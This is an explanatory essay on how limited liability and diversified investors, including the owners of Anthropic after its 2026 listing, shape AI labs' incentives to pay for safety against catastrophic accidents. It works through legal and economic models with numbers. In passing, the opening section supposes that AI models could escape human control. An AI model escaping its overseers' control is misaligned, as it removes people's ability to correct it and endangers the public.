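# Limited liability, diversified investors and the risk of AI catastrophe

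## What does limited liability protect, and who owns the frontier AI companies?

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose what they invested in a company but do not owe its unpaid debts or damages. It applies to almost every business corporation, including the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many AI researchers, some of them at the labs, think these models could one day cause harm on a very large scale, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. If a lab caused more damage than it could pay for, its shareholders would lose their shares, and the victims, or whichever government stepped in, would bear the rest of the loss. Economists and lawyers have long argued over whether this leads companies to take too many risks with other people's safety. The question is more complicated for AI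 because many of the funds and companies that own the labs also hold a great many other investments.

### The company and its shareholders

In law, a company is a person separate from its owners. It signs contracts, owns property and answers lawsuits in its own name. Some of those lawsuits concern torts, which are civil wrongs, such as negligently causing injury, for which the victim can claim damages. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim must show that the company owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused the injury. If the victim proves this, the court orders the company to pay enough to put the victim, as far as money can, in the position they would have been in without the injury.

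The name "limited liability" is a little misleading, because the company itself owes the whole award and has to pay with everything it has. Suppose a firm with $10 million in assets and $5 million of insurance loses a case for $40 million. The victims collect at most $15 million, leaving the other $25 million unpaid. The firm goes bankrupt, and someone who paid $1,000 for its shares loses $1,000. An employee who personally did the wrong can still be liable for it. *Limited Liability* (Carney 1998), a survey of the legal and economic literature, points out that managers generally are not liable for their subordinates' wrongs unless they took part.

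Carney finds limited liability in the medieval Italian city-states, where outside investors in a trading venture risked only the money they had put in. It was the general rule in the United States after 1830, and Parliament extended it to registered English companies in 1855 and 1856. The main argument in England was that companies had trouble raising capital because investors, especially wealthy ones, avoided companies that could cost them everything they owned.

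Before the statute, many eighteenth-century English firms wrote into their contracts that creditors could claim only the assets of the business. The statute therefore mostly saves some drafting when a company deals with lenders. But it also protects shareholders against claims from passers-by whom the company injures, a protection they could never have obtained by agreement because a contract binds only the people who sign it.

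### Why a bank can charge for the risk and a stranger cannot

A bank that lends to a company knows that the shareholders' liability is limited and charges more interest to cover the risk. Suppose a safe one-year loan pays 4%, and the borrower has a 2% chance of failing and repaying nothing. To earn the same return on average, the bank needs an interest rate *r* such that 0.98 × (1 + *r*) = 1.04, or about 6.1%. The company pays about two extra percentage points even if it never fails. The bank can also demand collateral, forbid certain gambles, or decline to lend. Carney reports general agreement that where creditors deal with the company by contract, the company bears the cost of its shareholders' protection through more expensive credit.

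Someone living downwind of a chemical plant has not negotiated terms with the company that runs it. If the plant injures them, lawyers call them an involuntary creditor, meaning someone a company owes money to even though they never agreed to deal with it. An AI lab's customers have a contract with the lab and can ask for better terms or buy elsewhere, but patients in a hospital that an AI-assisted cyberattack has shut down may never have heard of the lab.

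Carney treats the tort case as much harder to settle, partly because lenders who stop a borrower from taking wild risks may also protect strangers. But this protection is limited, because a bank loses as much when a borrower fails over a $10 billion accident as when it fails over a $10 trillion one.

### The layers between a victim and an investor

There is usually more than one barrier between a victim and the people whose savings finance a lab. Suppose a worker's pension fund invests through a venture capital firm. The firm pools its clients' money in a limited partnership, which buys shares in the lab. The pension fund is a limited partner, so it can lose only what it has committed. The general partner runs the partnership and is liable for its debts, but it is normally a company itself, so its liability stops at its own assets. To reach the worker's savings, a victim would have to get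 past the lab's limited liability, then the partnership's, and then the separate legal existence of the pension fund.

Actual ownership is more complicated than that chain. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised $13 billion in September 2025, its listed investors included the venture firms Lightspeed and General Catalyst, funds belonging to the asset manager BlackRock, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC, and the pension fund Ontario Teachers' (Anthropic, 2025). In this round, Ontario Teachers' invested directly rather than through a venture firm.

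Investment by cloud companies adds another layer of limited liability. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are hyperscalers, very large cloud-computing companies that both finance AI labs and supply them. Owning Anthropic shares does not by itself make Google liable for Anthropic's torts, and Google's own shareholders are one layer further removed. They include index funds, which buy a slice of every company in a market index, and the savers who invest in those funds can lose only what they paid in. A person who buys one Anthropic share through a phone app has fewer layers of protection than these savers, but a single layer is enough to shield that person from victims' claims against Anthropic.

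Most of the owners in these chains are diversified investors, who spread their wealth over many assets so that the failure of one matters little to them. A pension fund with 0.5% of its money in a lab loses that 0.5% if the lab becomes worthless. Some people own part of a lab without having chosen to. Anthropic was not yet in the S&P 500 index of large American companies when it listed, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), but anyone with a fund that tracked the index already owned a small part of Anthropic through Amazon and Google.

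### Anthropic after its listing

Outsiders can see Anthropic's finances better than those of any other independent lab, because it sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to file a prospectus first. Anthropic expected a price of $70 to $78 a share in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), but the shares sold for $83. When the sale closed on November 20, Anthropic (2026) reported that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing holders who sold shares. Seven technology companies bought another $26.0 billion of nonvoting stock at the same price. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees, according to the final prospectus, as cited in Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Small investors could buy up to 20% of the public offering (Revell, *Anthropic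 begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026), which is less than 2% of the company.

Anthropic's valuation depends on which shares are counted. A basic valuation multiplies the share price by the number of existing shares. A fully diluted valuation also counts shares the company may still have to issue, such as those behind employees' stock options. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates both from the final prospectus. At $83 a share, the basic value is about $1.11 trillion, on 13.37 billion shares, and the fully diluted value is about $1.51 trillion, on 18.14 billion. The $1.5 trillion in the headlines was therefore the diluted figure. The $1.75 trillion that ABC News gave for the first day's close of $97.17 also seems to be diluted, since the basic value at that price was $1.30 trillion. By the second day's close, at $88.91, the basic value had fallen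 to $1.19 trillion.

The table shows the main holdings disclosed in the November documents, as percentages of the 13.37 billion basic shares. The prospectus gives slightly higher figures for Amazon (14.6%) and Google (13.4%) because it leaves out the extra shares that the underwriting banks later bought.

| Holder | Shares | Part of the company (basic) | Value at $83 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 1.94 billion | 14.5% | $161 billion |
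| Google | 1.77 billion | 13.3% | $147 billion |
| Nvidia (November purchase) | 120 million | 0.9% | $10.0 billion |
| AMD (November purchase) | 30 million | 0.2% | $2.5 billion |
| Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft (November purchases) | 12 million each | 0.1% each | $1.0 billion each |
| TSMC Partners (November purchase) | 6 million | under 0.1% | $0.5 billion |
| Buyers in the public offering | 1.13 billion | 8.4% | $93.5 billion |

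Others, chiefly founders, employees and earlier investors, own more than half of the shares. No venture investor has more than 5% (Technopolis News, *Anthropic reportedly prices IPO at $83 a share, above its range*, 2026). Voting power also differs greatly from ownership. The founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote, while Amazon's and Google's stock carries none.

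Amazon is a lender to Anthropic as well as a shareholder. It holds convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and full conversion would raise its stake to 23.6%. An ownership cap lets only some of the notes convert at a time. At the offer price, the unconverted notes would be worth about $128 billion as shares. If Anthropic failed before they converted, Amazon could claim repayment as a creditor, ahead of every shareholder. But on Cape Fear Advisors' figures, the outstanding principal is only about $5 billion, far less than the notes would be worth as shares.

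Amazon and Google are Anthropic's two largest outside shareholders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, puts Amazon's cash investment at about $18 billion and Google's at about $33 billion, including its purchase in November. Measured by market value, their losses in a collapse would be several times larger. They would also lose a customer that has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. These potential losses are very large, but each has a limit that does not depend on how many people an accident hurts.

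### The other labs

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has announced no plans to list, as Technopolis News noted in November, so outsiders have no prospectus in which to check its cash or share count. After OpenAI's reorganization in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27% on a diluted basis, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held about 26%, and employees and other investors, including the Japanese group SoftBank, held the rest. Later fundraising will have changed those stakes. Microsoft now owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic, so when a customer switches from one to the other, Microsoft loses less than the lab the customer leaves.

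The remaining big American developers are part of companies with other businesses. SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, raised about $75 billion when it listed in June 2026. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) puts its value at the listing at $1.77 trillion. ABC News put it at about $1.95 trillion in November. Neither account includes a share count, so these figures could be based on basic or diluted shares. SpaceX's shareholders own a rocket business as well as an AI business. Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook, fund their models largely from search and social media advertising.

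Whether a victim can reach a rich parent company's assets depends on which company built and ran the model. If the parent did, all of its assets, including advertising profits, are available to pay the claim. If a subsidiary did, limited liability protects the parent like any other shareholder unless a court disregards the separate company, which courts seldom do.

### What a court could collect

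Anthropic's market value of $1.11 trillion is its latest share price times the number of shares, and the company does not have that money. The share price reflects profits that investors expect in future years, and a disaster for which Anthropic was liable would destroy much of that expectation within hours. Selling new shares to pay the victims would then raise little, because the buyers' money would already be owed to the victims.

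Cash is a better guide. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports from the October filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Not counting what the company has spent or earned since, the $117 billion from the listing brings its cash to nearly $250 billion, an amount very few companies have ever had.

Victims could not count on getting all of Anthropic's assets, because its suppliers could have claims too. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing, and Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of its commitments falls due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. In an American bankruptcy, a supplier whose contract Anthropic broke would have a claim for its losses. Suppliers with collateral would come first, and the others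 would rank equally with victims. Suppose victims were owed $1 trillion, suppliers without collateral were owed $500 billion, and $250 billion was left. Everyone would get about 17 cents on the dollar, so victims would get $167 billion. The suppliers' losses might well be less than $500 billion, since they could rent the same machines to someone else.

There is also little hardware to seize, relative to the size of the business, because Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Google, Amazon and other suppliers, which own the chips. Google and AMD have still to provide up to $10 billion and $2.5 billion in financing, respectively, but on conditions that a company in the middle of a catastrophe would probably fail to meet. The remaining assets are the models, whose resale value after such an event is unknown, and any insurance.

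Carney points out that the bigger a company is, the less its shareholders gain from limited liability in tort, because the company can pay for more of the harm it does. Anthropic has some $250 billion in hand and could pay for nearly any accident that courts have ever dealt with, so limited liability makes no difference to its shareholders in those cases. It begins to matter when damages run into the hundreds of billions. The threshold has only recently been this high. Anthropic's whole funding round of September 2025 brought in $13 billion, and the threshold will fall again if the company spends its money on computing faster than it earns more.

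## How does a capped loss change the risk that shareholders want a company to take?

Suppose a company has assets worth *A* on the day its bills fall due. It owes *D* to lenders and suppliers and *H* in damages to people it has injured. The shareholders keep whatever is left over, or get nothing if the bills come to more than the assets. Their payoff is

max(*A* − *D* − *H*, 0),

meaning the larger of the two numbers in the brackets.

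### Why a share resembles an option

Shares with a capped loss have the payoff of a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price. *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt* (Merton, 1974) treats the shares of an indebted company as a call option on the whole company, with the company's debts as the price. The shareholders pay the debts and keep the company if it is worth more than it owes, and leave it to the creditors if it is worth less.

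An option gains value when the underlying asset becomes more volatile, because the holder benefits from better good outcomes but loses nothing more when bad outcomes get worse. For example, a company that owes $60 million and is certain to have $100 million will leave its shareholders with $40 million. Its managers could instead take a gamble that leaves the company with either $150 million or $50 million, with equal chances. The company would still have $100 million on average, but the shareholders would get $90 million half the time and nothing the other half, for an average of $45 million. The extra $5 million comes from the lenders, who were certain to get $60 million but would now get an average of $55 million. The shareholders would still gain if the good outcome were $145 million, even though the gamble would then lose money on average.

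Jensen and Meckling (1976) used this reasoning to explain why nobody lends $100 million to an entrepreneur who has put in only $10,000. Such an owner would favor projects with very large payoffs and very small chances of success. A lender who expects the company above to gamble will lend only $55 million in return for a promise to repay $60 million, ignoring interest. The owners then pay for the gamble in advance, so they have a good reason to offer the lender terms that rule it out.

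Merton, interviewed in Mitchell's *Model Mind* (2004), describes a risky loan as a risk-free loan combined with a guarantee that the lender will cover any shortfall in the company's assets. Strangers whom the company might injure have in effect given its shareholders the same guarantee, but they never get the chance to bargain over it and are not paid for it.

### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, asked what happens to safety when a party could not pay for an accident it might cause. The party spends *x* on care, the chance of an accident is *p*(*x*), the harm from an accident is *H*, and the party has *E* to lose. More care lowers the chance of an accident, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. Society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*) × *H* is as small as possible. A party that must pay for every accident, but only up to *E*,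 will minimize *x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*H*, *E*). In Shavell's illustration, a person with $30,000 treats an accident that costs $100,000 like one that costs $30,000.

When *E* is smaller than *H*, this person spends too little on care, and if *E* is small enough, they spend nothing. Otherwise, the shortfall depends on how effectively spending reduces the risk. For example, if doubling the spending always halves the risk, the best amount to spend is proportional to the square root of the spender's potential loss. A company that stands to lose only 15% of the harm it could cause would then spend about 39% of the right amount.

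The same gap affects whether a company takes up a dangerous activity at all. Shavell describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility weighs the plant's benefits against the chance of losing $100 million, so it may build a plant that does more harm than good on average.

A company in this position also has no financial reason to make a ruinous accident less severe. Shavell's model leaves this out because it treats the size of the harm as fixed. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an AI developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, while the other is more profitable but carries a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Having to pay for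 either accident would take everything the developer has, so it has no financial reason to give up the extra profit.

### A precaution that costs $5 billion a year

Suppose a lab's shareholders have $1.5 trillion to lose, which was Anthropic's fully diluted value at its offer price (The Straits Times, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Suppose also that the lab has a 0.1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 trillion of harm, about a third of annual US economic output. Spending $5 billion a year on safety would eliminate this risk. The probability, harm and cost are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.

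The precaution saves society 0.1% of $10 trillion, or $10 billion a year, twice its $5 billion cost. It saves the shareholders 0.1% of $1.5 trillion, or $1.5 billion a year. If they care only about the value of their shares, they will decline to spend $5 billion to save $1.5 billion.

The calculation uses the lab's market value because shareholders would lose all of it in a collapse, whether or not any of it reached the victims. It does not use the roughly $250 billion in cash that victims could hope to collect from a company like Anthropic, and it ignores what shareholders might lose on their other investments.

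The table varies the value of the lab and the size of the harm, keeping the 0.1% risk and the $5 billion precaution.

| Value of the lab (*E*) | Harm (*H*) | Society saves per year | Shareholders save per year | Who gains from the precaution? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $150 billion | $10 trillion | $10 billion | $0.15 billion | Society only |
| $1.5 trillion | $10 trillion | $10 billion | $1.5 billion | Society only |
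| $6 trillion | $10 trillion | $10 billion | $6 billion | Both |
| $12 trillion | $10 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion | Both |
| $1.5 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Neither |
| $1.5 trillion | $100 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | Neither |

When the harm is no larger than the lab's value, the cap makes no difference. The shareholders of the $1.5 trillion lab turn down the precaution against a $100 billion or $1 trillion accident, and rightly, because it costs more than the harm it prevents. The cap can also reduce the damages shareholders would pay without changing their decision. If the lab were worth $6 trillion, they would escape $4 trillion of the damages and still buy the precaution. With these numbers, they would start buying it once the lab was worth $5 trillion.

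Even with the cap, the shareholders of the $1.5 trillion lab would pay $1 billion a year to remove the risk of the $10 trillion accident. The cap leads them to reject worthwhile measures only when those measures cost between $1.5 billion and $10 billion a year. How much the cap matters in practice therefore depends heavily on what effective safety measures cost. If most of them are cheap, limited liability is a smaller problem than the size of the possible harm suggests.

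On the other hand, the example assumes that the lab would certainly owe damages for all the harm it caused. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives reasons to doubt this. If a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company's model. Judges also sometimes find ways to limit damages they consider enormous or indeterminate. If the shareholders thought they had only a 50% chance of losing their money after an accident, the precaution would be worth $0.75 billion a year to them.

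### When negligence produces more care than strict liability

The discussion so far has assumed strict liability, under which the lab must pay for any accident it causes, however careful it was. Under the negligence rule, the lab pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, American AI developers already face negligence claims by default, and a court could conceivably apply strict liability to frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like storing explosives in a populated area. But courts are reluctant to add to the list of such activities.

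Negligence can produce more care than strict liability when a company could not pay damages in full, even though it looks like the more lenient rule. Shavell explains that reasonable care frees the company from liability altogether under negligence, but only makes liability less likely under strict liability. The two rules give the same result for the $5 billion precaution, because a lab that has no accidents owes nothing under either.

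Suppose instead that the lab can halve the yearly risk, from 0.1% to 0.05%, for $1 billion a year. This saves society $5 billion a year, so a court that knew the figures would expect a reasonable lab to do it. Under strict liability, the precaution reduces the shareholders' expected loss from $1.5 billion to $0.75 billion a year. That $0.75 billion saving is less than the precaution costs, so they decline. Under negligence, a lab that has taken the precaution owes nothing even if the accident happens. The shareholders' expected loss therefore falls from $1.5 billion a year to zero, and they agree to spend the $1 billion.

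If the same precaution cost $2 billion a year, shareholders would refuse it under both rules, although society would gain $3 billion on net. The advantage of the negligence rule also depends on the lab surviving an accident for which it owes nothing. Customers and regulators might well put a lab out of business after it caused a $10 trillion disaster, however careful it had been. In that case the shareholders would lose $1.5 trillion under either rule, and the negligence rule would give them no extra reason to take care.

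Ramakrishnan favors negligence for AI partly because of how companies behave near insolvency. A general counsel can tell the firm's leaders that good testing might save the company in court, an argument that strict liability takes away. But one of Ramakrishnan's own examples suggests that this only goes so far. A developer with $5 billion in assets has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm, and can choose between three safety programs:

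- one costing $10 million, which cuts the risk to 1%
- one costing $50 million, which cuts it to 0.5%
- one costing $200 million, which cuts it to 0.1%

Under strict liability, the developer does best with the cheapest program, which has an expected cost of $60 million, including the remaining 1% chance of losing $5 billion. A negligence rule could lead it to choose the $50 million program instead, if that were enough to satisfy a court. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would also give it a significant incentive to adopt the $200 million program. On these figures it should not, because a developer that did nothing could expect to lose only $100 million. Yet the $200 million program is easily the best for society, since it prevents $3.8 billion of expected harm.

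There is also a technical dispute about the ranking. Shavell treats care as effort, which does not use up money, but MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence when companies have to pay for care in cash. Victims cannot collect cash that a company has already spent on safety, so if the company goes bankrupt, they in effect pay for part of that spending. This effect hardly matters for a very large company with a small chance of an accident. In the $1 billion example, it is worth about half a million dollars a year to the shareholders, who would need another $250 million a year before strict liability made the care worthwhile for them.

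Under a negligence rule, a lab that takes reasonable care doesn't have to pay for the harm its models still cause, so it may release more dangerous models than it would if it had to pay for all the harm. The law professor Gabriel Weil uses this point to argue for strict liability for AI. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model can itself be negligent if the remaining risk is too high, and cites a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use.

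### Free insurance

Simkovic (2018), in *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown*, describes limited liability as mispriced insurance. A normal insurer covers specific risks up to a limit and charges more for greater risks. Limited liability covers shareholders against disasters of any kind or size, including ones nobody has thought of, essentially for free. Simkovic does not believe a private insurer would sell such a policy at any price.

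In the example, a $10 trillion accident at a $1.5 trillion lab leaves at least $8.5 trillion in excess damages, the part of the award that the company cannot pay. With a 0.1% chance of this each year, a fair premium for the cover would be $8.5 billion a year. This is also the difference between what the $5 billion precaution saves society and what it saves the shareholders.

A capped loss acts as free insurance, which rewards bigger bets. Simkovic imagines an investor with $900 million who has a 90% chance of gaining $100 million and a 10% chance of losing $900 million. The bet yields nothing on average, and the investor could pay if it went wrong. If the bet were five times larger, the investor would gain $500 million or lose $4.5 billion. The average for society would still be zero, but the investor could lose only $900 million, so the bet would be worth $360 million to the investor. If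 the investor instead made the bet through a limited liability company funded with $100 million, its value would rise to $440 million. The extra $80 million would come entirely from people who could otherwise have claimed the investor's other $800 million.

Shareholders can also reduce what they have at risk once the company is operating. Simkovic compares dividends, share buybacks, interest and generous pay to a one-way valve that lets money out in good years. Courts seldom order anyone to return routine payments made while the company appeared solvent, so victims of a later disaster can claim only on what remains. If the $1.5 trillion lab paid out $500 billion over several years and its value fell to $1 trillion, removing the risk would be worth $1 billion a year to its shareholders, down from $1.5 billion, even though the danger to everyone else would be the same.

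Anthropic has so far raised huge sums from shareholders, but it has also committed to pay two of them, Google and Amazon, more than $230 billion for computing. Anthropic needs the computing, so these payments are not dividends. But if Anthropic caused a catastrophe, the victims could not claim any profit that Google and Amazon had made from the payments.

Simkovic does not expect lenders to guard against all the losses that shareholders can ignore. If a company has $50 million from shareholders and $50 million from lenders, the shareholders bear the first $50 million of losses and the lenders bear the next $50 million. Neither group bears any losses beyond that. A company can benefit from limited liability even without going bankrupt, because victims who fear it might go bankrupt will often settle for less.

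Hou (2023), in *Limited shareholder liability on corporate tort rethink*, argues that greater liability makes companies more careful but also smaller, and sometimes stops valuable projects. If customers, workers and others besides shareholders gain enough from a company's growth, limited liability can do more good than harm. In Hou's model, this is most likely for companies with advanced technology and little competition, while full liability may be necessary in highly competitive markets where rivals can easily copy the product. The frontier labs have advanced technology but also face strong competition, so the model does not clearly favor either rule for them.

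Even if labs deserve a subsidy, capping their liability is a strange way to provide it. The subsidy grows with the size of the disaster a lab might cause, and a lab that sold equally useful models with no risk of a $10 trillion accident would get none of it. The cap can also leave victims with very little. Hou gives the example of Manville, an asbestos company that filed for bankruptcy in 1982 when it faced more than 16,500 lawsuits. Its compensation fund had over $2 billion, but as of 2019 it was paying successful claimants only 5.1% of their claims, and none of the shareholders had to contribute.

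### Does a trillion-dollar lab already have enough to lose?

A lab worth $1.5 trillion has some reason to be careful even though its shareholders' losses are capped, because a scandal much smaller than a catastrophe could destroy the future profits on which that value rests. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds that market forces already encourage care over small risks and over accidents involving a company's own products, but do so much less when a catastrophe would fall on people who are not its customers.

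The reply works well for an accident that does $100 billion of harm, which Anthropic could pay for in cash. If the accident also drove away customers or led a government to close the lab, shareholders could lose the full $1.5 trillion, fifteen times the harm. They might then want more safety than the harm alone would justify.

It also works for a $1 trillion accident, at least as far as incentives go. The shareholders would lose $1 trillion if the business kept its value and $1.5 trillion if it collapsed, so they would have at least as much reason to prevent the accident as society does. But if the business collapsed, the company's cash would cover at most a quarter of what the victims were owed.

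The reply fails if the accident would cause $10 trillion of harm. The shareholders still strongly want to avoid it, but they bear only 15% of the harm and will pay for safety accordingly. A measure that cut the harm to $2 trillion, without making the accident less likely, would save society $8 billion a year and the shareholders nothing. The shareholders would also take a risk that paid well enough, even with $1.5 trillion at stake. Suppose an early release would add $50 billion to the lab's value but bring a 1% chance of the $10 trillion accident. The shareholders would want to go ahead, because they would gain nearly $50 billion for an expected loss of 1% of $1.5 trillion, or $15 billion. Everyone else would face an expected loss of $85 billion.

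The restraint also weakens whenever the share price falls. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $97.17, The Straits Times reported. The fall reduced what its owners stood to lose in an accident by about $260 billion, on the fully diluted share count, for reasons unrelated to safety. A struggling lab worth $15 billion could be running a model just as dangerous, and removing the same risk would be worth only $15 million a year to its shareholders. If investors expected the government to rescue a lab it considered too important to fail, they would have even less to lose.

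Human extinction is different, because nobody would be left to sue, to pay or to hold shares. Even at $1 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would come to $8,000 trillion, and the lab's shares are worth about 0.02% of that. Unlimited liability would not directly deter shareholders from risking extinction, since no court could collect from them afterwards. They still have a strong reason to avoid it, because they and their families would die too, and limited liability does not weaken that reason. But a shareholder who considers only those deaths ignores almost all of the eight billion. Liability could reduce the risk of extinction only indirectly, if it made a lab take more care to prevent disasters that people would survive and the same precautions also made extinction less likely.

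## Does diversification make investors more or less tolerant of an AI catastrophe?

Diversification makes investors worry less about losing an AI lab, but it can also make them worry more about the damage the lab could do to their other investments. A founder whose whole fortune is in one lab has strong reason to fear its collapse, whereas a pension fund with 0.5% of its money there would hardly notice unless the collapse resulted from a disaster that also damaged the fund's other investments.

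### Less fear of ruin

Suppose a company can take a gamble with a 60% chance of doubling its value and a 40% chance of destroying it. The gamble raises the company's value by 20% on average, but a founder with no other wealth would probably refuse it. An investor with equal stakes in 100 companies, each taking a separate gamble of this kind, would want them all to go ahead, because the investor's chance of losing money overall is less than 2%.

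American company law encourages managers to think like a diversified investor. *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (Armour and Gordon, 2014) explains that boards pay managers in stock options partly to encourage them to take more risk, and that courts rarely penalize directors for informed decisions made in good faith. In *Joy v. North* (1982), a federal appeals court reasoned that the riskier choice may well be best for diversified shareholders, because gains in some stocks will outweigh even great losses in others.

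For most companies, diversified investors' weaker fear of ruin does little harm, and it keeps nervous managers from dropping good projects. It matters more for a lab that could do $10 trillion of damage, because an owner's fear of ruin can partly make up for limited liability. Diversified shareholders of the $1.5 trillion lab in the earlier example would pay $1.5 billion a year to remove a 0.1% chance of losing everything. A founder with no other wealth might pay $3 billion or more, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than fires cost them on average.

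According to Simkovic, one benefit of limited liability is that it overcomes investors' fear of risk. Diversified investors have much less of this fear, so for them limited liability mostly shifts losses onto other people.

### Why a venture fund wants its companies to gamble

Most of the profit in venture capital comes from a few investments. Broughman and Wansley (2023), in *Risk-Seeking Governance*, cite figures from a large investor in venture funds, for whom about 6% of investments produced about 60% of the returns. The best funds also had more losing investments than the others.

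A hypothetical fund puts $10 million into each of 20 startups. Each startup can follow a cautious plan that is certain to double the money, or a bold plan with a 5% chance of returning 60 times the money and a 95% chance of returning nothing. If all 20 are cautious, the fund's $200 million becomes $400 million. If all 20 are bold, it becomes $600 million on average, but with a 36% chance that every startup fails.

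The fund's managers have an extra reason to prefer the bold plan. They typically receive an annual fee of 2% of the money committed and 20% of any profit, known as carried interest, but they do not have to repay 20% of a loss. The cautious plan would earn them $40 million in carried interest. The bold plan would earn them about $94 million on average, of which $14 million comes from not sharing the losses when all 20 startups fail.

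Now suppose the bold plan also gives each startup a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 trillion accident. The fund can lose only its stake, which is worth $30 million on average, so this risk costs it about $30,000 per startup, while the bold plan earns it $10 million per startup. The public's expected loss, which wouldn't appear in the fund's accounts, is about $10 billion per startup.

Founders may resist the risks that diversified investors favor, since most have nearly all their wealth in a single startup. The venture capitalist Josh Kopelman compares his funding to jet fuel and says that some founders do not want to build a jet. Broughman and Wansley argue that venture capitalists persuade such founders with an unwritten bargain. A founder who takes big risks may get to sell some shares early, stay in charge when the company struggles and receive some protection if it fails. Venture investors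 also usually buy preferred stock, which pays them first when a company sells for a disappointing price. The founder then gets little from a modest success and has more reason to try for a huge one.

These risks are mostly commercial, such as growing too fast or selling at a loss, though Broughman and Wansley also include defying regulators. A lab can gamble its investors' money on an enormous data center without endangering anyone. The bold plan threatens the public only if the quickest way to a huge payoff is also more dangerous, as it would be if a lab skipped safety tests to release a model first.

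Success also makes a venture fund less diversified. If one of the 20 startups succeeds and the rest fail, the fund's entire $600 million is in one company until the fund sells its stake. The managers could lose $80 million in carried interest if that company collapsed, so they may become much more careful or sell as soon as they can. The pension funds that supplied the money usually have only a small part of their wealth in venture capital, so they remain diversified.

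### When the accident damages the rest of the portfolio

All of this assumes that one company's failure doesn't affect the investor's other holdings. Armour and Gordon wrote after the financial crisis of 2007–09, when that assumption had proved badly wrong for banks. In their example, a bank's shares are worth $1 million. Its manager holds half of them, and diversified shareholders, who also own $100 million of shares in other companies, hold the rest. The bank can adopt a strategy with a 90% chance of earning $333,000 and a 10% chance of making its shares worthless. The average gain is $200,000, split equally between the manager and the diversified shareholders.

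If the bank's failure would also knock 10% off the value of every other company, the diversified shareholders face a 10% chance of losing $10 million, an expected loss of $1 million. The strategy therefore leaves them $900,000 worse off on average, while the manager still expects to gain $100,000.

The bank's share price would probably rise if it took the risk, even if its diversified shareholders expected to lose overall. A diversified shareholder who sold the bank's shares would still suffer if the bank failed but would no longer get any of the profit, so the shares are worth more to everyone when the bank takes the risk. The same could happen at an AI lab. Its shares might jump on news of a reckless release even if most of its shareholders expected to lose from it overall, and a manager paid according to the share price would then benefit from a decision that those shareholders expected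 to hurt them.

The precaution from the earlier example shows how much this could matter. It costs the lab *c* = $5 billion a year and removes a *p* = 0.1% chance of an accident that would destroy the lab's value, *E* = $1.5 trillion. Suppose an investor owns a fraction *s* of the lab and a fraction *m* of all other listed companies, which would together lose *L* in the accident, after any compensation. The precaution saves this investor *p*(*sE* + *mL*) a year on average and costs *sc*, the investor's share of the lab's bill. Dividing both by *s*, the investor gains if

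*p*(*E* + (*m*/*s*)*L*) > *c*.

Someone who owns only the lab has *m* = 0 and would pay $1.5 billion a year, as before. A universal owner, such as a large index fund, holds a slice of nearly the whole market, so it also owns companies that others harm. If it holds the same fraction of everything, *m* equals *s*. When *L* is $5 trillion, half of the total harm, the left side is $6.5 billion, so this owner supports the precaution.

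| Investor | *m*/*s* | *L* | Would pay up to, per year | Supports the $5 billion precaution? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owns only the lab | 0 | $5 trillion | $1.5 billion | No |
| Owns ten times as large a fraction of the lab as of other companies | 0.1 | $5 trillion | $2.0 billion | No |
| Owns the same fraction of everything | 1 | $5 trillion | $6.5 billion | Yes |
| Owns the same fraction of everything, but most of the harm falls outside listed companies | 1 | $1 trillion | $2.5 billion | No |
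| Owns the lab only through companies that hold a quarter of it | 4 | $5 trillion | $21.5 billion | Yes |

Whether an investor supports the precaution depends on the ratio *m*/*s*, not on how many different assets the investor holds. A pension fund with thousands of holdings could still be in the second row if it had invested heavily in the lab through a venture fund. With *L* at $5 trillion, an investor supports the precaution only if the ratio is at least 0.7.

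The last row roughly describes an S&P 500 fund when Anthropic listed, since the fund owned Anthropic only through Amazon and Google. Such a fund would support spending up to $21.5 billion a year to prevent $10 billion a year of expected harm, because other shareholders would pay most of the cost. A universal owner can therefore want too much caution as well as too little.

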